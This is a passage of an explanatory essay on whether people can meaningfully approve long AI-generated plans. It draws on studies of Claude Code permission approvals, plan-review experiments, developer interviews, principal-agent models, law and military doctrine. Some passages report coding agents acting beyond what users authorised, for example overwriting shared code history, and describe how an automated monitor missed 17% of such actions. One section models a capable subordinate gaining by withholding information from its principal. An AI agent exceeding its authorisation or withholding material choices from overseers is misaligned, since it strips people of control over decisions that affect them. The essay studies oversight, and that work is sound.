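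The list of decisions may also be incomplete, because the model could only attribute choices it had first identified as decisions. Breznau and colleagues suspected that most of the variation among their research teams came from choices that researchers hardly notice making.

It is difficult to work out after the fact what a user agreed to, even for a system built to do it. Anthropic instructs the automated check in Claude Code to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the check treated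 this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

### What people approve and what they refuse

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An earlier company post put the approval rate for single actions at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads each one carefully will approve 97. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a researcher has to slip in one they should refuse.

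Anthropic tested how well people review an AI agent's permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

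The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default in place of asking the user. The test suited the check, which looks for exactly this kind of command. The testers were also working on someone else's code and risked nothing of their own. Developers protecting their own projects might do better, but they would have to do several times better for their review to count as reliable. Low stakes alone don't explain the decline over a session as well, since the stakes were just as low at the start, although paid testers may get bored faster than people doing their own work.

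Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. With the automated check as the default, people are mainly left to review the plan and the finished work.

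The 39% figure for plans is therefore the encouraging one, because it shows that people don't agree to everything an agent proposes. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and people can compare it with what they had in mind. People who ask to see a plan probably also want to check it.

But Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected plans. They may have spotted a mistake, changed their minds or wanted one more feature. These are all reactions to the top level of a plan, so the rejection rate doesn't show how well users review the choices below it. Suppose the health service's board rejects the first heart-disease plan because it would close a rural hospital, then approves a second version that keeps the hospital open. The board has rejected half of the plans it received, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, but the under-75 rule could be in both versions without anyone having noticed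 it.

### Plans that look right

Rejecting plans helps only if people reject the right ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an AI assistant that handled six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, the assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps, up to three levels deep, and then carried it out. The researchers chose three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither.

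The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 63 who could only watch. Its third column is calculated from the researchers' figures for how often trust matched the quality of the plan.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
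| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a week in Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these participants trusted a flawed plan, nearly as many as trusted a sound one (87%). He and colleagues think the plans misled people by being plausible, since all of them had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

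The currency plan was flawed because one step contained both transactions. The software could carry out only one action per main step, as participants had learned in a tutorial, so it never made the second transaction. When people could edit the plan, between 10% and 13% of runs came out right.

The scoring is a little harsh on the participants. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it produced the correct result 78% of the time, so people who trusted it to work were usually right.

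The trip to Japan is closer to the problem of long plans, because the plan itself was sound. While carrying it out, the assistant had to choose one of several suggested itineraries, and it often picked one that didn't match the request. People who trusted the plan had judged it correctly but still got the wrong holiday. Even when participants had to approve or correct each action before it ran, only 22% or 23% ended up with a correct result.

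Letting people edit the plans didn't reliably help either. Editing improved the currency plan slightly but lowered the average quality of all three sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. For the alarms, correct results fell from 95% to 75% when the assistant carried out the plan alone, and from 89% to 82% when participants also checked each action.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and current agents would handle most of these tasks easily. Participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, so they had little reason to think hard about a task involving an alarm clock. The findings about the assistant are out of date, but those about the people may still hold, because better models also write more convincing plans.

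Later work reached a similar conclusion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how people check an agent's record of its steps, and found that participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, so listing an agent's buried choices may not be enough to help people judge them correctly.

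In a controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. They readily caught faulty work when something visibly failed, but often missed defects with no visible sign, and stayed confident when they did. In a smaller earlier study, 12 people could describe times when they had stopped checking properly, but they may not have noticed at the time.

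These experiments all test whether people can find mistakes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) plants more realistic errors than most, such as a missing essential step in an AI-written plan, but the reviewer still has a right answer to find. The under-75 rule isn't a mistake of this kind, because nothing fails when the planner adopts it. If people tend to miss defects without visible signs, they will probably also miss choices without them, although none of these experiments tested that.

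### The shortcuts that developers take

Professionals who use agents every day might review agents' work better than paid testers do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most had at least seven years of programming experience.

Before the agent started, they put a lot of effort into writing standing instructions, drafting plans with it and cutting large tasks into small ones. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one in another part hours later. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

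When the work came back, they relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, so they checked the plan instead of the code. One said that he looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. This shortcut has since become safer, because Bai and colleagues found that the best agents now follow their own plans closely. But even an agent that follows its plan perfectly still has to make the choices that the plan doesn't mention.

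Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This is the most defensible form of the division of labour, because the person who writes the tests decides what counts as done. But some developers also used tests that the agent had generated. The agent then does the work and sets the standard for judging it, just as the heart-disease planner does when it picks the counting rule.

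Many developers skimmed, checking function names or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent most in areas they knew least about. One shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although agents with the same habits can make the same mistake.

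Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and code is harder to follow when someone else wrote it. Each time the agent fixes one problem, the developer has to review everything again, because the agent may have changed other things too.

Some developers also reviewed more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of any software that other teams depended on, because colleagues would ask him in meetings exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations he planned to throw away. Adjusting scrutiny this way makes sense as long as the reviewer can tell which choices are important. But in the heart-disease plan, a reviewer would probably study the budget split and skip the counting rule.

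Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, and longer tasks would leave more to review at the end. The interviews show which shortcuts exist, but not how common they are or how often they let a problem through.

### What a plan tells the person reading it

What plans contain matters if people rely on them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 public software projects for plan files, in which a coding agent and its user set out a piece of work before the agent begins. The study found 85 files, averaging 876 words, in ten projects. It sorted their sections by the kind of information in them, and a file can contain several kinds.

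| Kind of section | Plan files that contain it | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 | 64% |
| Files and locations to work on | 46 | 54% |
| Tests and other checks | 40 | 47% |
| Background on the project | 29 | 34% |
| Architecture and design | 26 | 31% |
| Design constraints and decisions | 21 | 25% |

Only a quarter of the plans had a section for the constraints and decisions the agent should respect, while nearly two thirds had one for the steps. Someone reading a typical plan learns what the agent will do and where, but has to work out which steps involved a choice between real alternatives. Few of the plans show signs of later reconsideration, since 78 of the 85 appear only once in the project's history.

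Most of the sample comes from one Salesforce project, which supplied 66 of the files, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. The 19 files from the other nine projects show a similar pattern, with 20 headings for steps and seven for constraints and decisions, but that is a small sample. Most plans probably never reach a public project, and the plans developers save may differ from those they throw away. A plan can also state a decision inside a list of steps without giving it a heading.

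Abubakar and colleagues recommend that the makers of coding tools prompt agents to include steps, locations and tests in every plan by default. That would make plans easier to carry out, and the tests section would help approvers because it often contains the success criteria. But a standard template with no place for decisions would make it normal to leave them out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a tool that instead has the agent ask the user about any unresolved consequential choice in a plan before starting work that depends on the answer.

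### Saying more at the start

People who doubt they will catch a bad choice later can try to rule it out in advance. Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals who were experienced with AI tools to imagine a project lasting a few months and write two briefs for it, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI. They had 20 minutes for each. The briefs averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for the colleague.

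The researchers compare the brief for a colleague to a compass and the brief for an AI to railway tracks. Participants gave the colleague a purpose, some open questions and room to change direction, because they expected a person to infer what they hadn't spelled out. They expected an AI to follow the wording but miss the intent, so they specified the outputs they wanted, the sources to use and when to stop and check in. One engineer thought much of a person's value on a project lies in choosing which requirements to meet first, and he didn't expect that from an AI.

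Nobody carried out any of the projects, so the study can't show whether the longer briefs would have worked better. The participants had in mind models that have since been overtaken, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7, and they might trust a current model with a shorter brief. They also said that people often don't know clearly what they want when a project begins, which a more detailed brief can't fix. Dewey would have expected them to find out what they want partway through, while weighing the means.

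A detailed brief can keep important choices with the person who writes it. One researcher wanted a review of the academic literature on how technology harms disabled people. She told the AI to get her approval of its search criteria before searching, and to show her its scheme for sorting the papers. These are low-level choices, but they determine which papers count, and so what the review can find. She could reserve them for herself because she knew from experience where such reviews go wrong. A health board that had never commissioned a screening programme would not know which choices to reserve.

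To handle choices that nobody foresees, another participant, a designer, told the AI to contact him whenever it was uncertain and to report daily on whether its thinking had changed. This works only if the AI recognises that it has something to be uncertain about. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely handed back an impossible subgoal until it had the relevant facts. A planner that copied the under-75 rule from a standard table of health statistics might not be uncertain about it, so its daily reports to the board wouldn't mention it.

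## Can approval count when the approver has not seen the details?

People are bad at reviewing the work of AI agents, but they have long approved work they couldn't check. Ministers sign budgets they haven't read in full, patients agree to operations they couldn't describe, and generals approve attacks and leave the details to captains. If those approvals count, a health board's vote for an AI planner's 400-page plan may count too. Whether the comparison holds depends on what makes approval good enough in the older cases.

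### Why an uninformed boss says yes

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from economics. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) models a principal, who has the right to decide, and a subordinate, who looks for projects on her behalf. The pair could be a board of directors and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student.

At first all the projects look the same. One would be best for the principal, giving her a payoff of B. One would be best for the subordinate, perhaps because it helps his career or takes less work, giving him a payoff of b. His favourite project would give her αB on average, and hers would give him βb. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the two people's interests agree. Each of them would also find at least one project very bad.

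The principal and the subordinate each choose how much effort to put into studying the projects. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the principal learns them, she picks her favourite, whatever he has proposed. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, they undertake no project.

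The principal has good reason to accept a proposal she can't judge. If she refuses, she gets nothing, and if she picks another project blindly, she may choose a terrible one. The subordinate's favourite project is worth αB to her on average, which is more than nothing. So she accepts it, and the subordinate has real authority even though she could overrule him at any time.

The players' expected payoffs are

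principal: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − cost of E

subordinate: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b − cost of e

Each of them studies the projects until a little more effort would cost more than it brings in, which gives two conditions:

(1 − αe) × B = marginal cost of E

(1 − E) × b = marginal cost of e

The principal therefore checks less when she expects the subordinate to be well informed and to share her goals, and the subordinate works less when he expects her to overrule him.

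Suppose the principal gets 1 from her favourite project and 0.8 from the subordinate's, so α = 0.8. The subordinate gets 0.8 from his own favourite. Learning costs her kE²/2 and him e²/2, where a higher k means that she is busier or finds the subject harder. The two conditions become kE = 1 − 0.8e and e = 0.8(1 − E), which give E = 0.36/(k − 0.64).

When k is 2, the principal learns the payoffs in 26% of cases and picks her favourite option. In another 43%, only the agent knows the payoffs, and he gets his way. In the rest, neither learns them. The agent's choice therefore prevails in 62% of the cases that end in a decision. When k is 10, it prevails in 95% of them, even though the principal has the same formal authority.

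Her net payoff is also higher in the second one, rising from 0.54 to 0.62, because the subordinate works harder once he expects to get his way. This is the best argument for approving plans without reading them. The principal has lost nearly all control over which project they choose, but this loses her little, because a project that suits him suits her almost as well.

The conclusion changes if their interests diverge. The table repeats the calculation for a subordinate whose favourite is worth only 0.2 to the principal.

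| | Favourites agree well (α = 0.8), k = 2 | Favourites agree well, k = 10 | Favourites agree badly (α = 0.2), k = 2 | Favourites agree badly, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the payoffs | 26% | 4% | 46% | 9% |
| Subordinate learns the payoffs | 59% | 77% | 43% | 73% |
| Subordinate's choice prevails, among decided cases | 62% | 95% | 34% | 89% |
| Principal's payoff after her costs | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

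With a poorly aligned subordinate, the principal checks more when checking takes little effort, and being busy reduces her payoff by more than a third. She still accepts whatever he proposes when she is uninformed. At k = 10, the subordinate gets his way about nine times in ten whether he is well or poorly aligned, so someone who only watched her sign proposals could not tell the good arrangement from the bad one.

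In the model, the principal knows α. A real approver has to find it out, and approving proposals won't tell her. Aghion and Tirole call information "soft" when the other party can't verify it, so that a proposal is only a suggestion. If a health board accepts the under-75 counting rule, the yearly reports that deaths are falling on schedule don't help it learn whether the planner's priorities match its own.

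### What makes the rubber stamp more likely

In extensions of the model, the principal investigates less when a decision is urgent, because checking delays the project. She also loses real authority if she starts investigating late. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they receive if they wait for the documents before getting involved. A board that first sees its heart-disease plan as 400 finished pages is in the same position.

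A principal who supervises more people learns less about each one's work, so the subordinates show more initiative. The model implies that a firm should always give its managers somewhat more people than they can supervise well, because subordinates can count on an overloaded boss to leave them alone. A company that applied the same reasoning to AI agents would deliberately give its human reviewers more agents than they could supervise well.

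The subordinate gains from helping the principal learn the payoffs only if β is larger than e. If she learns them, he receives βb for certain. If she doesn't, he receives b with probability e. At k = 2, where e is 0.59, a subordinate who would get 70% of his best payoff from her favourite project gains by explaining everything, while one who would get 50% gains by keeping quiet. As e rises towards 1, even a fairly loyal subordinate does better by saying less. A very capable planner has a high e, so in this model its candour is harder to rely on.

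That result assumes that the planner prefers some plans to others and words its explanations to favor them. Developers might train an AI planner to explain its choices regardless of its preferences, and the model doesn't cover that kind of subordinate. But even a planner without preferences can write a summary that omits the counting rule because the rule looks like a technicality.

One footnote in the paper describes a simple protection. Suppose that one of the relevant projects would harm the principal, and that the subordinate can prove what each project does. She can then refuse to sign until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one, though she still won't know whether it is her favourite. A board could use this against a plan that closes a rural hospital, but only if it knew in advance which outcomes it regards as harmful. The under-75 rule would still pass, because the plan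 does reduce deaths.

A principal can also choose to leave a subordinate alone. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, start from the fact that a boss can always take back a decision she has delegated, so nobody below the top of a firm owns the right to decide. Delegation is a promise, which she keeps only as long as the future of the relationship is worth more to her than overturning the decision. The subordinate has the same reason to keep his side if he expects to bring her more proposals later. What each of them knows determines how tempted they are to break the arrangement.

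This explains how approval without checking can be sensible over many years, provided both parties have something to lose if the arrangement ends. The health board does, and the company that sells the AI planner would lose a customer, but it is hard to say what the planner itself would lose.

### Do government agencies only choose the means?

Democracies have tried the proposed division of labour on a large scale. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature writes their wishes into statutes, and agencies use their technical skill to fill in the details. Lawyers call this the transmission belt. In *Administration as Democratic Trustee Representation*, Jackson (2024) lists its four assumptions: that the people have a will, that Congress reproduces it, that Congress writes it down accurately, and that officials apply it straightforwardly. She rejects all four, and the last matters most for AI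 planners.

The US workplace safety statute, for example, allows the Secretary of Labor to set standards that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe work. According to *Is OSHA Unconstitutional?*, an article about the safety agency the Secretary oversees, this language seems to leave the Secretary to choose among a wide range of principles. The Secretary could limit a toxic dust to remove every significant risk that industry can afford to remove, or only those risks whose removal is worth the money. Both choices fit the words of the statute, but different numbers of workers would fall ill under each. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the law in a ruling reprinted in the *Allstates Cert Petition Appendix* (2024), because it found an "intelligible principle" in the statute, which is all US courts require.

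*The Political Literacy of Experts* argues that, in regulation generally, nobody can apply a term like "acceptable risk" without taking a stand on values that reasonable people disagree about.

Richardson applied his account of specification to government in *Democratic Autonomy*. He argues that legislatures hand agencies more than narrow technical questions of means. An official acting on a vague statute must decide what its aims amount to and which gives way when they conflict, and so helps to settle the ends. Richardson objects more to the procedure than to the results. *Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?* (2009) explains that people inside the agencies have more power over specific decisions than an average citizen has, and that there may be no democratic justification for the difference. Richardson calls this bureaucratic domination. He thinks modern societies need agencies anyway,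 so he proposes to reform them and to involve citizens in deliberating over what they decide.

Policy choices can look like administrative details. In *Democracy Administered*, Bertelli imagines an Italian *questore*, an official responsible for public order, who receives notice that an extreme political group wants to protest in the central square. The law lets her set the time and place if she has evidence of danger. She could pick a time when opposing groups can easily come and argue back, or a site so hard to reach that only the protesters would hear the speeches. In choosing, she also decides how much a democracy should expose people to views that most of them reject.

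Zacka (2018), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes bureaucracy as the place where a society puts its abstract values into practice and works out the tensions between them. There are too many of these decisions for legislators to make themselves. Mathews (2016), in *Minimally Democratic Administrative Law*, counts 2,244 active US rulemakings in autumn 2015, of which 149 would each affect the economy by $100 million or more.

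Some defenders of agencies answer that officials can make these choices without taking sides by aiming at efficiency. According to the Independent Institute's summary, the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that the administrative state needs discretion to govern efficiently, and that a liberal society can accept this discretion because efficiency is politically neutral. This works for the choice between two printers, but not for the heart-disease plan, where someone has to choose whether to count deaths or years of life before anyone can tell which programme is efficient.

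Jackson has a better reply. She accepts that officials settle ends but denies that this makes them undemocratic, since elected legislators also use their own judgment about what voters would want if they had a view. Officials can act as trustees, who decide in the name of everyone and expect to hear objections from anyone. She thinks the transmission belt is harmful as well as inaccurate, because voters have no grounds for complaint if an agency is only filling in the details of their own orders. The 80-year-olds in the heart-disease plan could end up in the same position if they were told that the board chose the goal and the planner only found the means, because they would have nobody to argue with about the counting rule.

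Mathews asks less of government than Richardson does. He would have judges check most agency decisions lightly, but demand a stronger justification when a decision hurts someone badly enough to suggest that the agency ignored their interests altogether. Judges would look at who bears the loss, so they could catch a counting rule that gives no weight to deaths after 75, however far down the plan it sits.

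*Is Bureaucracy Compatible with Democracy?* challenges Richardson from the other side. It compares his reforms with Max Weber's classic analysis of bureaucracy and concludes that an organisation that adopted them would no longer be a bureaucracy. If that is right, the more a society relies on expert hierarchies that run on their own rules, the less its citizens can share in settling the ends. Most people seem to have accepted the hierarchies. Holst and Molander describe dependence on experts as a basic fact of modern democracies, and say that citizens tolerate a great deal of it because they trust the institutions around it.

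### When the rules become the purpose

Organisations also acquire ends that nobody chose. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the displacement of goals in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Officials learn to follow rules strictly because strictness usually serves the organisation's purpose, and in time following the rules becomes an end in itself.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. According to a newspaper report Merton quotes, the Department of Labor turned him down because he had left the country, though he had done so to serve on an American expedition under the American flag. The residence rule presumably existed to test an applicant's attachment to the United States.

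Peter Blau (1955) described a similar case at a state employment agency in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy*. Everyone in the agency knew that it existed to find people work, but its managers judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so the interviewers hurried through as many as they could. When the managers began to count how many people each interviewer placed in jobs, some interviewers hid job openings from their colleagues.

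These cases make the record of human organisations less reassuring. The legislators who approved the citizenship law and the employment service approved sensible purposes, but their approval didn't cover the administrative decisions about what would count.

### A private company and a federal regulator

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered how much an approval must involve. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries, and that telecommunications companies must pay into. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the fund with the help of a private non-profit company, which forecasts the programmes' costs and the contributing companies' revenue every quarter. Those forecasts determine the rate that telecommunications companies pay. Under the FCC's rules, the forecasts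 take effect if the Commission does nothing for 14 days.

The challengers argued, among other things, that the private company was in effect setting a tax and the FCC was approving it with little scrutiny. The Court disagreed, six to three. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC had kept the decision for itself, since the company only advises and the FCC can reject its figures.

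In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ruling rests mainly on formal authority. That would do little to justify an approval nobody had thought about, but the company has little to decide. The FCC's rules forbid it to make policy or interpret unclear provisions, and it must ask the Commission when the rules are unclear or don't cover a situation. That leaves it with forecasting, and a forecast can be wrong without changing what the fund is for.

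An AI planner bound by the same rule would have had to stop at "deaths from heart disease" and ask the board which deaths count, because the instruction didn't say. The ruling therefore supports approval without close checking where the subordinate has no open questions left to decide.

### What a patient has to know

A patient who agrees to a heart bypass doesn't legally have to approve each stitch, and a list of the stitches wouldn't help her. The UK Supreme Court settled what she does have to know in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

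Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and diabetic mothers tend to have large babies. In such births there is a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought it very unlikely to cause the baby serious harm. She also believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was usually not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen.

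Until then, British courts had mostly asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have withheld the information. The Supreme Court replaced that standard with a duty to take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The Court added that percentages alone can't determine whether a risk is material, and that a doctor doesn't meet the duty by bombarding the patient with technical detail.

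This test depends on how much a choice would matter to the person approving the plan, however deep in the plan it lies. The stuck shoulders and the under-75 rule pass, while the stitches fail. The rule passes easily, since any board member with an elderly parent would want to hear about it, and the alternative of counting every death would pass too. The obstetrician left out the risk because she thought it would have changed the decision, which suggests that it mattered.

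*Montgomery* leaves the doctor to decide which alternatives are reasonable. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court held that doctors may use professional judgment to decide this, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports them. In the court's example, a doctor considers ten possible treatments and reasonably rules out six. She must tell the patient about the other four, including those she likes less, but she needn't mention the six. A planner with the same freedom could leave the all-ages count off the board's list, but there would need to be a body of professional opinion against which a court could test that choice.

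The law also limits what a surgeon may do after discovering something new during an operation. In the Canadian case *Murray v McMurchy* (1949), a doctor performing a caesarean on a patient found tumours in the wall of her womb. He thought another pregnancy would be dangerous, so he tied her fallopian tubes while she was unconscious. The court held him liable because there was no immediate danger and he could have waited to ask her. Tying her tubes probably served her health, which was the purpose of the operation, but the decision about having more children was hers.

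Consent to surgery works less well in practice than in law. In *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, Falagas and colleagues (2009) reviewed studies of what patients understood and found adequate overall understanding in only six of the 21 that measured it. Courts still accept such consent if the doctor made a reasonable effort to explain. Patients also rely on the surgeon's training and on a hospital that would be held responsible if something went badly wrong.

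A patient also consents to risks to her own body, while the health board would be accepting risks for, say, two million other people, most of whom will never see the plan. So the board should probably expect at least the surgical standard, and it would have to ask what is material to the people the plan affects as well as to itself.

### Orders that leave the method open

Armies go further than hospitals and expect subordinates to choose subgoals. The Prussian general staff developed the practice in the nineteenth century. The US Army now calls it mission command, and its current doctrine is *Mission Command* (2019). A commander gives each subordinate a task, the reason for it, and a short statement of the purpose of the whole operation and the situation that should exist at the end. The commander leaves most decisions about how to carry out the task to the subordinate.

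Suppose a battalion has to cross a river, and its commander orders a company to take a hill so that the enemy can't watch the bridge. The captain finds the hill empty and the enemy's observers on the next ridge. If she knew only the task, she would occupy the hill and report success while the observers directed fire at the bridge. Because she knows the reason, she takes the ridge instead. Her commander never approved that subgoal, but would have been annoyed if she had asked.

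This is the strongest case for the division of labour, because the subordinate changes the plan and still does what the commander wanted. This works only if the order includes the reason for the task, and the health service's instruction did not. If the board had added that it wanted people of every age to benefit, a competent planner would have had grounds to reject the under-75 rule.

A statement of purpose doesn't settle every tradeoff, so in armies the commander decides the biggest ones directly. When two companies both need the artillery, the commander has usually already named one of them as the main effort, which takes priority. That decision plays the same role as w, the number in the heart-disease example that sets how much a death before 75 counts compared with a later one. Under mission command, the commander sets these weights and lets the captains choose the subgoals.

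Commanders also check their subordinates' understanding before an operation through a backbrief, in which the subordinate explains how she intends to accomplish the mission. The commander can tell in a few minutes if the subordinate has misread the purpose, without going through her fire plan.

The practice has failed when subordinates pursued the intent too eagerly. At Spicheren in August 1870, a Prussian division attacked French troops on high ground because its commander thought they were retreating. Neighbouring units joined the battle on their own initiative, and together they won. But the battle was costly, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, hadn't planned it. It disrupted his plan to trap the French army with all his forces, though every officer there could have said he was serving the purpose of the campaign.

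*Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011) traces how the American, British and Israeli armies adopted mission command in their doctrine but struggled to practise it. Officers need years of shared training before a commander can trust them to read a two-sentence intent the way he meant it.

### What approvers rely on

In all these settings the approver relies on something other than her own inspection, most clearly on liability. A surgeon who conceals a material risk can lose a lawsuit, and an officer who exceeds her orders can lose her command. Nobody can sue or demote an AI planner, though people can sue its maker or the health service. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) extends that option by counting software as a product, and it applies to products sold from December 2026. But the directive compensates people for injury and damage caused by a defect. The under-75 rule is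 not obviously a defect, and no family could show that their grandmother was one of the 200 people who would have lived under the other rule.

Professional norms guide conduct before anything goes wrong. A doctor learns during training what patients expect to be told, and colleagues who share the norms would notice if she stopped telling them. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the written standards of conduct that developers train them to follow, and a model may follow these more consistently than a tired doctor would. But the developer writes those standards itself, and no outside body can strike a model off a register. No profession has yet settled what an AI planner must disclose to a board, whereas the British courts in *McCulloch* had a body of medical opinion to consult.

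Repeated dealings give an approver evidence about α, the degree to which a subordinate's favourite projects suit her. A minister who has worked with the same official for ten years knows his habits, and the official knows he would lose her trust if he gave her a bad surprise. Board members could get to know a planner in the same way, and they could test it on old decisions far more often than any official would tolerate. But developers replace their models every few months, so over a ten-year heart-disease plan the board would have to learn the leanings of many planners.

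AI could also make checking easier, which would lower k. The board can question a planner at any hour and ask for the same plan under five different counting rules. But it is uncertain whether this helps, because a planner that answers questions quickly also writes long plans quickly, and the clearer interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed didn't make reviewers meaningfully more accurate.

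Shared background is the hardest to judge. Models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and when AI agents repeated the immigration study, most of their estimates fell close to those of the human teams. A planner's general knowledge may let it understand a board better than many of the board's own staff do. But it lacks the local knowledge that lets a captain read a two-sentence order correctly. A doctor who moved to the region would hear within weeks that a chief executive had lost her job over the last attempt to close a rural hospital. The planner would know this only if someone had written it down and given it the document.

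## Which arrangements would leave the decisive choices with people?

Reviewing every choice in a long plan is impractical. At 30 seconds each, the 19,531 choices in the imaginary seven-level plan would take about 163 hours, or roughly four working weeks. In a two-hour meeting, a board could review about 240 of them, or 1.2%, so its control over the plan depends on which 240 it sees.

If the members work down from the top, they will finish the top four levels and reach 84 of the 625 choices on the fifth. In the layered model with independent choices, those 240 choices account for 95% of the variation in the result when r is 0.1, but only 27% when r is 0.3. If the members pick 240 choices at random instead, they have a 1.2% chance of coming across the under-75 counting rule.

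An AI system that picks the right cases for human review can need much less of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability with human help, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other only 29.6%. Presumably the second was better at identifying the cases that needed a person.

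### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a planner can either make a choice itself or put it to the board. It should ask when the chance p that its own choice would be wrong, multiplied by the loss L from that mistake, is greater than the cost c of asking:

p × L > c

Suppose the planner thinks there is only a 10% chance that the board cares equally about deaths at all ages. If the board does, the under-75 rule leads to 200 more deaths a year, so the expected loss is 20 lives a year. The table applies the same reasoning to smaller choices, again with invented figures, including £300 for the board's time to answer each question.

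| Choice | Chance that the board would want something else | Loss if it would | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count only deaths before 75 | 10% | 200 deaths a year | 20 deaths a year | Yes |
| Open clinics only on weekdays | 30% | 10 deaths a year | 3 deaths a year | Yes |
| Use a printer that can print only in English | 50% | 4 deaths a year | 2 deaths a year | Yes |
| Use the cheaper of two equally good printers | 5% | £400 | £20 | No |

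*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version for AI agents. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve the result it expects, then subtracts the burden of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive net value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from asking the question that would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. Asking whether the board prefers blue or green leaflets might remove a lot of a planner's uncertainty, but the answer would hardly affect anyone's health.

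The rule depends on the planner's estimate of L. A planner that judged its options by the under-75 target would find no loss, because the plan that favours nursing prevents fewer of the deaths that the target counts. To avoid this, the planner would have to estimate the loss under several views that the board might reasonably hold, including the view that all deaths count equally.

The cost c also includes more than the board members' pay, because when a board has time for only 240 questions, each one takes the place of another. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this problem for a person helping with several tasks at once. In that setting, an agent that searches for an answer itself leaves the person free to help elsewhere.

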